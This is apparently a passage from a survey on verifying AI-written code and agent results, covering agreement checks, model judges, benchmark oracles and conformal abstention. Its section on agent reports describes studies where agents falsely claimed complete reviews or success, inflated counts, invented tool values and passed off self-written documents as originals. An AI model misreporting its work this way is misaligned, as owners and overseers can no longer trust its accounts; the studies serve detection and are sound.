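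Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, tested the agreement score on difficult programming problems. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku each write 50 programs per problem, ran them on inputs GPT-4o had generated, and returned a program only if enough of the 100 agreed. This filter cut the share of returned answers that were wrong from about 65% to 2%, but the system answered only 36.8% of the problems.

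The 2% is probably optimistic for new problems, because the researchers chose the required level of agreement using the same problems that produced that figure. They also excluded problems with several valid outputs. On an easier benchmark, four wrong programs passed the filter, and in all four the models had misunderstood the problem. Adding one clarifying sentence to each problem description fixed all four programs.

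Whether two scripts agree also depends on the inputs. Two café scripts that treat returned goods differently give the same total in any week without returns. If one week in ten has returns, a comparison over four past weeks has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of including no returns and so missing the difference.

### What disagreement proves

If two programs give different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be right, at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a lower bound on the error rate. Let E be the probability that a generated program gives a wrong output on a typical input. Let I, which they call incoherence, be the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs. Two programs can differ only if the first is wrong or the second is,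 and each of those has probability E. Therefore:

I ≤ 2E, or E ≥ I/2

In the café example, two scripts drawn at random from the 50 disagree 55% of the time if the same script can be drawn twice, so at least 27.5% of the scripts must be wrong on last week's data. The actual figure is 38% if the largest group is right and 76% if the second group is. The bound holds in both cases, but it doesn't show which group is right.

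The researchers tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs:

| | MBPP (426 tasks) | HumanEval (164 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with errors on which the programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Average error, all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Average error when all programs agreed | 19% | 5% |

There were no false alarms, but an alarm means only that at least one of the ten programs is wrong, and the one the owner uses may be right. Agreement was much weaker evidence. On MBPP, it reduced the expected error from 30% to 19%, which is still far too high to trust a result on agreement alone.

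Extra programs helped less and less. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten exposed 72% and 50 exposed 81%. The cost for all 426 tasks rose from $1.76 to $8.81 and then to $43.95. Making the model's output more random also helped, because its mistakes then varied more. But sampling more programs cannot expose a mistake that every program makes.

### Confident and Wrong

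*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often an agent fails a task on every repeated run. The study used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, with ten from each of five Python projects. An agent reads a report and submits a patch (a change to the code). The bug counts as fixed if the patched program passes the project's tests.

Four models attempted each task five times, starting afresh each time, which gave 1,000 runs. Mehta called a task a silent semantic failure if a model submitted a patch in all five runs and none of the patches worked:

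| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Silent semantic failures (of 50 tasks) | Their share of the model's failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

Ranking the models by how often they submitted a patch would have put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini fixed more bugs than GPT-5. For most tasks, a model's five runs either all succeeded or all failed, so repeating a failed task was unlikely to help, and matching runs were little evidence that they were correct.

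A model's wrong patches for the same task seem to have repeated the same idea in different code. Mehta describes them as "nearly identical", which overstates how similar their code was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in their text averaged between 0.18 and 0.39, depending on the model, compared with 0.01 for patches to unrelated tasks. Their similarity in meaning was 0.80 to 0.91, compared with 0.48 to 0.57 for unrelated tasks. Some of this resemblance is inevitable, since patches for the same bug usually change the same part of a program.

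In one task, a program for astronomers was converting one type of data to another when users added it to a table. The right fix was to remove the conversion. Claude thought the task was to keep the conversion and add a warning about it, which took 30 to 50 steps per run. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps. Neither model fixed the bug in any of its five runs, so comparing these two companies' models might well have shown agreement.

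Across all tasks, GPT-5 had silent semantic failures on 19 and Llama 4 on 33, with 17 tasks in common. Dividing those 17 by the number of tasks on which either model failed silently gives an overlap of 0.49. Llama 4 failed silently on so many tasks that about 12 or 13 would have overlapped by chance. Still, eight tasks were never solved by any of the four models, and seven were silent semantic failures for at least three models. Another 16 were silent semantic failures for only one model, and in those cases a second model could have helped.

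Mehta also used another 750 runs to try to prevent the misreadings. Asking the models to explain the bug and their plan before editing left Claude's success rate at 65% and raised GPT-5's only from 44% to 46%. Asking GPT-5 to start by writing a failing test left its success rate at 44%, though its silent semantic failures fell from 19 to 16.

In a smaller experiment on ten tasks, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started, so the right response was to change nothing. Each model still edited the code in 60% to 90% of its runs.

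The study covers only 50 programming tasks, one simple agent framework, and models that newer ones have since outperformed. A project's tests can also reject a good patch or accept a bad one. Mehta did not run an agreement check on the patches' behaviour, so the study shows that failures repeat but not how often such a check would have accepted them.

### Why shared misreadings defeat agreement

Agreement is strong evidence only if programs make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of three café scripts has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and even then they may give different totals. If all the errors come from one misleading phrase in the request, the three scripts are wrong together 20% of the time and give the same wrong total, so the second and third scripts add no evidence.

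Some scoring methods treat full agreement as the best possible result. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which all the programs behave alike and the score indicates high confidence. *Functional Entropy* points out that confidence is highest when this happens, whether or not the code is right.

Using models from different companies should make errors less similar. Ravuri and Amarasinghe found that their remaining hard errors generally occurred when one model settled on a single misreading, while a mixture of models tended to disagree and return nothing. Mehta's eight unsolved tasks suggest that mixing models has limits. It also doesn't help with errors in the data, since scripts by 50 different models could all misread the case price for oat milk.

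### Asking a model to find the error

A language model can also read the request and the result and judge whether they match. In tests by Gong and colleagues, the simplest version, asking a model whether its own work is right, performed poorly. They designed an error detector, SQLens, to do better on database queries.

SQLens collects 14 warning signals about a query. Nine come from the database or general rules, and these include a filter that matches no rows and a join between columns that the database doesn't link. The other five come from a language model, which checks, for example, whether another column could answer the question equally well or whether the query doesn't account for something in the instructions.

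Each signal is unreliable by itself, and nobody has labelled the queries as right or wrong. SQLens therefore uses weak supervision, which estimates the reliability of each signal from how the signals agree and disagree across many queries. It combines the signals into a probability that each query is wrong, then trains a classifier on these probabilities. When the classifier flags a query, a language model tries to repair the most serious problem first. Finally, a model chooses between the repaired query and the original.

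Gong and colleagues tested SQLens on queries from four systems, using the BIRD benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the queries and also served as the judge:

| Source of the queries | Wrong queries found by self-evaluation | Wrong queries found by SQLens | Fixed / broken by self-correction | Fixed / broken by SQLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10% | 49% | 22 / 21 | 66 / 16 |
| DIN-SQL | 43% | 76% | 233 / 24 | 303 / 20 |
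| MAC-SQL | 8% | 45% | 39 / 27 | 78 / 18 |
| CHESS | 16% | 45% | 23 / 11 | 40 / 12 |

With the plain prompt, asking the model to correct its own queries fixed 22 wrong queries and broke 21 that had been right, a net gain of one. SQLens did better on all four systems but still missed between a quarter and just over half of the wrong queries. Of the queries it flagged, 53% to 82% were wrong. It fixed only 40 of the 490 wrong queries from CHESS, the most accurate system.

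The paper reports that SQLens beat the best self-evaluation method by an average of 25.78 percentage points in F1, which combines precision and recall. The average covers seven comparisons on two benchmarks. On the queries from DIN-SQL, for instance, F1 rose from 57.4% to 78.9%.

The signals from the database were generally more reliable than those from the model. The signal for a wrong join was right at least 93% of the time on three of the systems, but it found only 16 wrong queries in total. It also relies on the database's record of which columns belong together. The faulty Jesenik query violated that record, and the café's files don't have one.

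### A judge for web scripts

*Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) describes TESSARA, a system for scripts that carry out tasks on websites. It first repairs code that doesn't run and steps that fail. After a script finishes, TESSARA uses a model to judge whether the task succeeded, based on the task description and the final page.

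The researchers compared this judge with manual checks on 150 random cases. The two agreed in 90% of them. The paper reports 7% false positives, where the judge passed a wrong script, and 3% false negatives, where it rejected a right one. It also gives a precision of 81.4% without defining it. Precision normally means the share of passed scripts that were really right, and these counts fit all the percentages:

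| | Script was right | Script was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 48 | 11 | 59 |
| Judge rejected it | 4 | 87 | 91 |

On this reading, the 7% is 11 of all 150 cases. Someone who sees only the 59 scripts that passed faces a higher error rate of 19%, because 11 of them were wrong. The judge was still useful, since 65% of the scripts were wrong before it rejected any.

Precision also depends on what share of the scripts are right. If 90% of them had been right and the judge had made mistakes at the same rates, about 99% of the scripts it passed would have been right. A judge's published precision therefore doesn't apply to a different set of jobs.

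TESSARA's judge is given only the final page, so it could miss a wrong step that isn't visible there. A judge given only the café owner's request and a total of £4,318.60 would have even less evidence. Without the script, the order sheet and the supplier's pages, it could do little more than decide whether the number looked plausible.

### Costs and blind spots

The three methods find different errors:

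| Method | Cost | Errors it finds best | Errors it shares with the original script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic testing | Time to think of relations, then extra runs without a model | Lost, repeated or inconsistently treated rows | Wrong definitions and wrong data that satisfy every relation |
| Agreement | Writing several programs | Random mistakes and requests that models interpret differently | Common misreadings and faults in the shared data |
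| A model as judge | One or more model calls per check | Mismatches between the request and the code or result | Misreadings that the judge also makes |

The cost of checking whether runs agree varies widely. In Valentin and colleagues' experiment, ten short programs cost about two cents per task. In Mehta's study, five runs of an agent cost about $3 per task with GPT-5 and $16 with Claude. SQLens makes about five model calls per query and takes less than 30 seconds.

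A café owner could reduce the cost by having a second company's model write another script once, then running both scripts every Monday and comparing the results without a model. The comparison should cover the cost of each order line as well as the total, because errors in different lines can cancel out. The second script should also collect prices from the website in its own way, because a redesign may then affect only one script. If it reads the first script's price list instead, both will miss the same products.

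If both scripts checked only the number, neither would detect that the oat milk price had switched to a price per case. A judge with access to the supplier's page might, because the page includes the words "per case."

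## How an agent should report doubt and what its owner can check

An agent's closing message may be the café owner's only account of how the script calculated its total. Several studies from 2026 compared such messages with records of what the agents had done, and the two often didn't match.

### Claims of finished work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief. Each model attempted five jobs 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of them. The files were short enough for every model to read in full, and each model was asked to report how it had scoped its review. The scoring was lenient, since a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

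Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The researchers had also planted defects in the files, to see what incomplete reviews missed:

| Review and final message | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and the agent admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and the agent didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
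| Incomplete, but the agent claimed to have read everything | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

After 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agents misled the reader, either by making a false claim or by not saying that the review was incomplete. The reviews that agents admitted were incomplete missed the most defects, so an admission was a useful warning. But the other three groups together still missed 45% of the defects, so the lack of an admission was not reassuring.

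These rates are probably too high for a café script. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also used only five jobs.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took a random sample of real conversations between developers and coding agents and checked 435 of the agents' reports against the logs. In 162 of the reports (37.2%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. A report typically contains several claims, so the share of such claims was lower.

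The researchers also sorted 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing some real work. One agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings, but the page still requested only 100. Another added four files to a list of six and reported 14 files instead of 10.

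False claims of success are rarer when someone else can check the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs in simulated customer service. The agent's last message claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the shop failures, but in only 3% of the telecom failures, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was gone. The telecom tasks also differ in other ways, so the customer's ability to check may not explain the whole gap.

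Having a second model read the conversation didn't help much in Advani's tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none of five judge models scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, because confident closing language swayed them. Yang and colleagues got better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, by having it compare each claim with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%.

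### Agents report the failures they are told about

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by asking it for values that it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance. The tool always returned something unusable. When the tool returned an explicit error, the model never invented a value or a false excuse, but when the tool returned the status "ok" with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, the model invented one or the other in 45% of cases.

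Adding one sentence to the instructions, which required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" as the status of the retrieval before answering, cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. A model that always wrote "FAILED" would have done perfectly on these questions, so the result doesn't show how often the model would report a failure when the retrieval had worked.

The café script should therefore not leave the agent to interpret an empty page 11. If a deterministic check finds fewer products than the website lists, the script can pass the agent an explicit failure, which agents report well.

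### A bad message and a good one

Suppose the script stops after page 10. It has prices for 200 of the 240 products, and 50 of the 300 order lines have no price. A bad message would be:

> Last week's orders cost £3,600. I collected the supplier's prices, matched them to your order sheet and added up the total.

The agent did collect prices and match them, so the second sentence is true as far as it goes. A better message would be:

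> I don't have a reliable total for 8–14 June. 50 of your 300 order lines have no price. The other 250 cost £3,600 before delivery charges and credits. I read prices for 200 of 240 products from the supplier's website today. Page 11 was empty, so I stopped there and didn't open page 12. I found and read 3 invoices, the newest dated 12 June, but I don't know how many the supplier sent. I assumed you want orders placed last week, not orders delivered last week, and prices without tax. I've attached a list of the 50 lines without a price, and I'll try the missing pages again at nine.

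The message states the problem first because the owner may read only the first line on a phone. It gives the number of products expected as well as the number found, since "200 products" alone sounds like enough. The script has no expected number of invoices, and saying so is better than writing "all invoices read". The message also gives the date of the newest invoice so the owner can notice if the supplier has stopped emailing them.

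The script should fill in these numbers from its own counts. If a language model writes them from memory, it can make the same kind of mistake as the agent that counted 14 files instead of 10. The message should also give the source of each file. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), some agents that couldn't obtain a document wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were the original, so a list of file names would have looked complete.

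In a normal week, one line is enough: "£4,318.60. 300 of 300 order lines priced, 240 of 240 products read, newest invoice 12 June." An owner who sees these counts every Monday may notice when one changes.

### When to ask and when to proceed

The agent could have settled the two assumptions in the message above by asking. *Ambig-DS*, the benchmark in which Stoisser and colleagues renamed the column to predict and added a decoy, also tested whether agents ask when they can. In 51 of its tasks, either of two columns could plausibly be the one to predict, and in another 61 the request doesn't explain how the predictions will be scored. Each task also has a clear version.

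The decoys were hard to tell from the real thing. The researchers rearranged the true column's values, so that both columns contained the same numbers, and adjusted the decoy to make it about as predictable. The right response was therefore to ask, or at least to mention the problem. In one condition, the agent could look at the data and then ask a single question of under 50 words, which another model answered truthfully. These are the results for the tasks with two columns:

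| Model | Wrong column, not invited to ask | Wrong column, one question allowed | Score on clear task | Score on ambiguous task | Score with one question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

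One answer recovered much of the lost score. Without that answer, agents kept quiet about the ambiguity even when their logs showed they had noticed it. At most 4% of final answers mentioned it in a way that let the user choose differently.

Getting agents to ask only when necessary was harder. Instructions that encouraged questions also led agents to ask them on clear tasks, and most of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions on the clear two-column tasks were about style. Under instructions that discouraged questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost perfectly on the two-column tasks, asking questions on 94% of the ambiguous ones and none of the clear ones. But when the scoring method was missing, GPT-5.4 never asked and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 5% of cases. No combination of model and instructions worked well on both sets of tasks.

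Real owners give vaguer answers than the model in this experiment, and they may be asleep when the agent asks. Their requests are also often ambiguous. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently recorded their interpretations of 405 business questions and initially disagreed on 179 of them (44%). An agent that asked about every possible ambiguity would exhaust its owner.

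A simple rule is that the agent should ask the owner when p × L > c, where p is the chance that the agent's reading is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost to the owner of answering. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has misread the café owner, who meant orders delivered last week. A wrong total does £5 of harm, and answering takes £1 worth of time. For a single total, the expected loss is also £1, so asking saves nothing on average. For a script that will run every Monday for a year, the expected loss is £52 if nobody notices the mistake, while answering still costs £1. The agent should therefore ask most of its questions when it sets up a scheduled job.

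The weak point of the rule is p, because agents are poor at recognising ambiguity. They can partly compensate by calculating the result under both readings of the request. "Do you want orders placed last week (£4,320) or delivered last week (£4,150)?" is easy to answer and shows the owner how much the choice changes the total. If the two totals differ by 20 pence, the agent can choose one and tell the owner which it used, though the gap may be larger in another week.

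When a new ambiguity turns up at seven on a Monday morning, the script can email a total and state its assumption, because the owner can correct the total later. If the script also had to pay the supplier, it should wait for the owner's answer before paying.

### FlowCheck: stating what should affect what

Stating an assumption helps only if the code follows it. An owner who can't read code needs another way to check. With FlowCheck, the system by Vir and colleagues for web applications, the user opens the application and clicks on its parts to complete a sentence of the form "When I take this action, these update". For the shop with the faulty promotional code, the user would select the "Apply" button, the box for the code and the total. FlowCheck turns this into a constraint:

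P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1

Here A is the user's action, w means the application writes a value, and r means it reads one. P is either 1, meaning the event must happen on every path through the code that the action can trigger, or 0, meaning it must never happen. It isn't an estimated probability, despite the notation. A program then searches the code, without running the application, for a path that breaks the constraint. In the faulty shop, it finds that clicking the button changes the message but never the total.

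The researchers wrote 14 to 21 constraints for each of four applications, modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack, and had an agent break 30 of them. FlowCheck found all 30, with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of three language models, found 26 when given a detailed list of features and things to check. The models tended to miss errors that involved several parts of the program. One detected that the Amazon copy did not save a favourite for some users, but classified this as intentional.

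The perfect score shows that FlowCheck can detect violations of constraints that someone has already written. The comparison tested only such violations and didn't have owners write their own constraints, so it doesn't measure how many errors an owner would find. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers collected 23 failures from applications that agents had built, and only 11 had the structure that FlowCheck can fully check.

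FlowCheck also checks where a value comes from, not how the program calculates it. It works on web applications, but a similar tool for the café script could require the total to depend on the order sheet, the price list and the invoices. That would catch a script that ignored the invoices, but not one that added the credits for returned goods instead of subtracting them.

### A specification that the owner can read

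Gathani and colleagues studied tools for what-if questions, such as how profit would change if a company spent more on marketing. They had three models write an interactive page, with sliders and charts, for each of 150 questions. Between 17% and 45% of the pages didn't work, depending on the model. Of the pages that worked, 35.5% to 81.9% got at least one part of the question wrong, such as the goal, a limit or the group of data to include.

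In one case, GPT-5 was asked how much two kinds of advertising had to increase to push sales above $950,000. It produced a complete page that showed the target as unreachable, with sales of at most $933,027. Its code had searched too narrow a range and trained its prediction model on the wrong data. In a corrected analysis, sales reached $1,253,612. A manager looking at the first page would have had no reason to doubt it.

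The researchers' alternative is to have the model first fill in a short specification with named entries for the outcome, the goal, the limits and the data to include. A fixed program then builds the page from it. For the café, such a specification might read:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Orders | Placed Monday to Sunday of last week |
| Cancelled orders | Leave out |
| Prices | Today's website price, without tax |
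| Delivery charges | Add |
| Credits for returns | Subtract |
| Order line without a price | Hold back the total |

The program calculates the total from the table, so changing "without tax" to "with tax" changes the result. An agent could also write a similar table to describe a finished script, but that description might be wrong.

Of 1,215 specifications, only 52.4% were right at first, and 520 of the 578 wrong ones would still have produced a working page. The method doesn't make models understand questions better, but it let people find the faulty entry without reading code. After they identified the type of error and a model attempted the repair, 80.4% were right, though some repairs introduced new errors in other entries.

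Researchers who knew the specification language found the errors. Gathani and colleagues did not test whether end users could do the same, and they regard such a test as the most important next step.

### How people check AI-written analyses

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that owners can reliably check an agent's work from a plain-language account. In eight tasks, ten marketing and sales professionals were shown such an account of how a model had analysed sales data. Although each task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best participants earned a bonus, the participants found no flaw consistently and all of them missed some serious ones.

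They were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks left out holidays, which any marketer knows about.

Virk and Liu then tried a clearer layout with 18 other people. In one task, the model was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the original ten participants had noticed this. Eight of nine noticed it when the new layout showed the method in numbered steps, but only four of nine did when each step also included alternative methods, perhaps because the technical detail distracted them. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, but the groups were too small to be sure.

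More explanation can make checking worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers that an AI had taken from documents. Explanations written by a language model made them faster but also more likely to accept wrong answers. Showing them the relevant passages also saved time and was a better compromise. For the café, this suggests putting the supplier's own words, "oat milk, case of 6, £10.80", next to the price instead of a paragraph on how the script reads prices.

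People who work with data every day often check only superficially. Of the 18 visualization practitioners in *Vibe Analysis* (2026), eight described looking for visible errors, five checked a few values and five compared summary figures such as the minimum and maximum. Only three compared the output with the raw data, and two read the code.

Experts check the source when the result matters to them and they can get to it. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of ten biologists using an agent, Claude Science, on their own tissue images. All ten inspected images to judge the agent's work. Its charts were static, so four opened the data in a separate image viewer. One needed 24 minutes from the first failed attempt to get a usable view. A café owner is unlikely to spend that long checking a milk bill, so the agent's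 message should link directly to the order lines and the supplier's page.

### What 135 alarms do to attention

Automatic checks can direct the owner's attention to the runs that need it, but false alarms use up that attention. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs give a wrong result. A check catches 80% of the wrong results and misfires on 10% of the right ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
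| Wrong result | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right result | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | **135** | **865** | **1,000** |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms (30%) are real. The check is still useful, because a result without an alarm has a 1.2% chance of being wrong (10 of 865), compared with 5% before the check.

An owner with 20 weekly automations has about 1,000 runs a year. The owner gets two or three alarms a week, and in many weeks all of them are false. At ten minutes each, the alarms take 22.5 hours a year, or 34 minutes for every error found. If the owner tires of them and ignores half at random, the owner corrects only 20 wrong results and misses 30.

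A less sensitive check can then lead to more corrected errors. Suppose a stricter threshold catches only 60% of the errors but flags 1% of correct results. It raises about 40 alarms a year, of which 30 are real. A person who trusts these alarms enough to investigate each one corrects 30 errors, ten more than the person who ignores half of the 135 alarms from the more sensitive check.

The share of alarms that are real also falls as scripts improve. If only five runs in 1,000 were wrong, the original check would raise about 104 alarms, of which four would be real. An owner annoyed by the false alarms could switch the check off, but would then have to spot the errors themselves, as happened with about 70% of the incidents in Wu's closely watched assistant.

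The wording of an alarm also affects how long it takes to check. The café owner might need ten minutes to investigate "Unusual price data detected". Checking "Oat milk was £1.80 last week and is £10.80 today. The supplier's page now reads 'case of 6'" takes a few seconds, and the owner can then tell the script how to handle the change.

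## How to evaluate correctness when nothing signals an error

An owner can check one script's results as they arrive. Anyone who wants to know how often an agent's scripts go wrong has to judge many results, which takes an oracle, a procedure that decides whether a result is right. The available oracles all make mistakes, and those mistakes distort the measured error rate:

| Oracle | Wrong results it can accept | Right results it can reject |
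|---|---|---|
| Reference answer for one dataset | A total that is right only by luck | A correct table with an extra column |
| Final state of a database | Correct records with a false message to the owner | Records that differ harmlessly from the expected ones |
| Several test databases | A query that repeats a mistake in the reference query | A correct query, if the reference query is wrong |
| Formal comparison of programs | Queries that differ only on tables too large for the search | Queries that differ only on unrealistic data |
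| Expert rubric | A mistake that no criterion covers | A sensible solution that the rubric didn't anticipate |
| Expert judgement | A plausible mistake that the experts overlook | A reading of the request that the experts don't share |

### Reference answers and final states

For database queries, evaluators usually run the generated query and a human-written reference query on one database and compare the results. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives an example of a wrong query that passes. The request is for employees who earn more than 50,000, and the query leaves out that condition. If all the employees it returns earn more than 50,000, the results match.

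An exact comparison can also be too strict. *SQLMorph* (2026) points out that it penalizes a query as much for a harmless extra column as for a real error, and proposes measuring the precision and recall of table cells instead. Suppose the café owner asks for the names and costs of ten products, and the script adds their codes. All 20 expected cells are there, so recall is 100%, but only 20 of the table's 30 cells were expected, so precision is 67%. Recall shows that nothing is missing, but precision still penalizes the script for a useful column.

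Someone also has to write the reference. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that the questions users ask a deployed system come without reference queries.

If an agent changes records, evaluators can compare them with the expected ones, as Li and colleagues did with ThinkingBox. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), a program creates the expected records by replaying the correct actions. Such a comparison can find errors that the user can't see. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to turn off automatic replies but stored the text "False" instead of the logical value false. Software commonly treats any non-empty text as true, so the replies effectively stayed on. The agent reported success and quoted the stored value as evidence. A comparison would catch this error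 only if it distinguished text from logical values.

Checking the final state can also reveal that good work was saved in the wrong place. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), an agent wrote an excellent briefing on competitors but saved the appointments and notes as files instead of adding them to the user's calendar and notes app. It failed the test, and a user who relied on the calendar would not have found the appointments there.

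Correct records don't prove that an agent worked carefully. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline agent that got full marks for its final records and message, although it hadn't looked up the booking again to confirm a cancellation. If the cancellation had failed silently, the agent would have wrongly assumed it had worked.

A stricter comparison can produce many false alarms. In *VeriEvolve* (2026), automatic checkers accepted 21 final states from one model, three of them wrong. Flagging every state that differed from a stronger agent's result caught all three, but it also flagged 10 of the 18 correct ones. Ignoring small differences would have missed one of the wrong states, which differed only in the line breaks at the end of a file.

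### SpotIt: searching for data that separates two queries

Testing queries on more data exposes some that matched the expected result only by chance. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) used language models to create new test databases from the wording of each question. Ten text-to-SQL models scored 3% to 14% lower than in tests on a single database.

*SpotIt*, from October 2025, instead searches for a database on which two queries give different results. It translates the queries into logical formulas and uses a solver, a program that looks for values meeting a set of conditions. For example, if one query selects numbers above 1 and another selects numbers above 2, they give different results on a table containing only the number 2.

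One question in the BIRD benchmark asks for the date of birth of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query and a generated query both return 28 August 1989 on BIRD's data. SpotIt found a database with a single patient, whose test result was "+-". On that database, the reference query returns the patient's date of birth and the generated query returns nothing.

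The reference query is the wrong one. It should exclude the results "-" and "+-", which both count as normal, but its condition amounts to "the result is not '-', or '+-'". The database treats the '+-' after "or" as false, so the query excludes only "-".

Another question is how many male patients with Behçet's disease met certain conditions. Both queries return 2 on BIRD's data, but if a patient has two examinations, one query counts him twice and the other once. The SpotIt paper considers both defensible, because the question could be about the hospital's workload or about the number of patients.

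One study compared the queries of ten text-to-SQL systems with the reference queries for 1,533 BIRD questions. The leading system's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 57.8% because 207 of its queries returned the same results as the reference queries on BIRD's data but different results on another database. The system dropped from first place to fourth.

The researchers inspected 50 of these differences by hand and attributed more than half to a faulty reference query, 26% to a wrong generated query, and 10% to an ambiguous question. For 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the ordinary test and then differed from the reference. The reference was faulty for 31 of these questions and the question itself was ambiguous for three, so the systems were wrong on only two.

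The search can also miss differences. It covered only tables of up to five rows, and it couldn't analyse roughly 3% to 6% of the query pairs that had passed the ordinary test. The databases it creates may be unrealistic, as in these two examples, where the patients were born in the year 1000.

### How often the reference is wrong

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reported errors in 52.8% of the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from the BIRD benchmark, and in 62.8% of 121 examples from another benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI agent looked for errors in the questions and reference queries, and human experts made the final decisions.

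In one example, the question is about school enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that also includes kindergarten. In another, the author swapped latitude and longitude. The audit also counted ambiguous questions as errors, so these percentages are not the share of reference queries that return a wrong answer.

Errors in the BIRD benchmark affect how systems rank. After experts corrected a random sample of 100 examples, a system called CHESS went from 62% to 81% accuracy and from seventh place to first among 16 systems. Someone choosing a system by the original ranking might have passed over the one that did best on the corrected examples.

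### A certificate for 10% risk that carried up to 20%

A system that is unsure of an answer can abstain, meaning that it declines to give one. Conformal abstention is a method of choosing how confident the system must be before it answers. It uses a set of questions for which an oracle has already decided whether the system's answers are right. The system then uses the lowest confidence threshold λ that meets this condition:

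(w(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of questions in the set, w(λ) is how many the system gets wrong if it answers only when its confidence is at least λ, and α is the permitted risk. With 254 questions and a permitted risk of 10%, the system may get at most 24 wrong, because (24 + 1)/(254 + 1) is just under 10%. The 1 added to each number allows for the next question.

If new questions come from the same source as the old ones, the system should answer at most 10% of them wrongly on average. This is a percentage of all questions, including those the system declines, which count as harmless. If it declines half of all questions and answers 10% of all questions wrongly, 20% of the answers it gives are wrong.

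The guarantee also depends on the oracle that labelled the first set of answers. Liu and colleagues measured this effect in September 2026 with their four text-to-SQL models on the Spider-Realistic questions. Each model wrote 50 queries per question, and the queries' agreement score served as the confidence score.

The usual practice is to judge correctness on the one database that comes with the benchmark. Liu and colleagues set the threshold using that database, with a permitted risk of 10%, and then judged the answers by a stricter test suite. The suite adds 24 to 59 databases for each of the benchmark's 19 database designs, and a query passes only if it agrees with the reference query on all of them. The measured risk rose by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points, depending on the model and how the researchers divided the questions.

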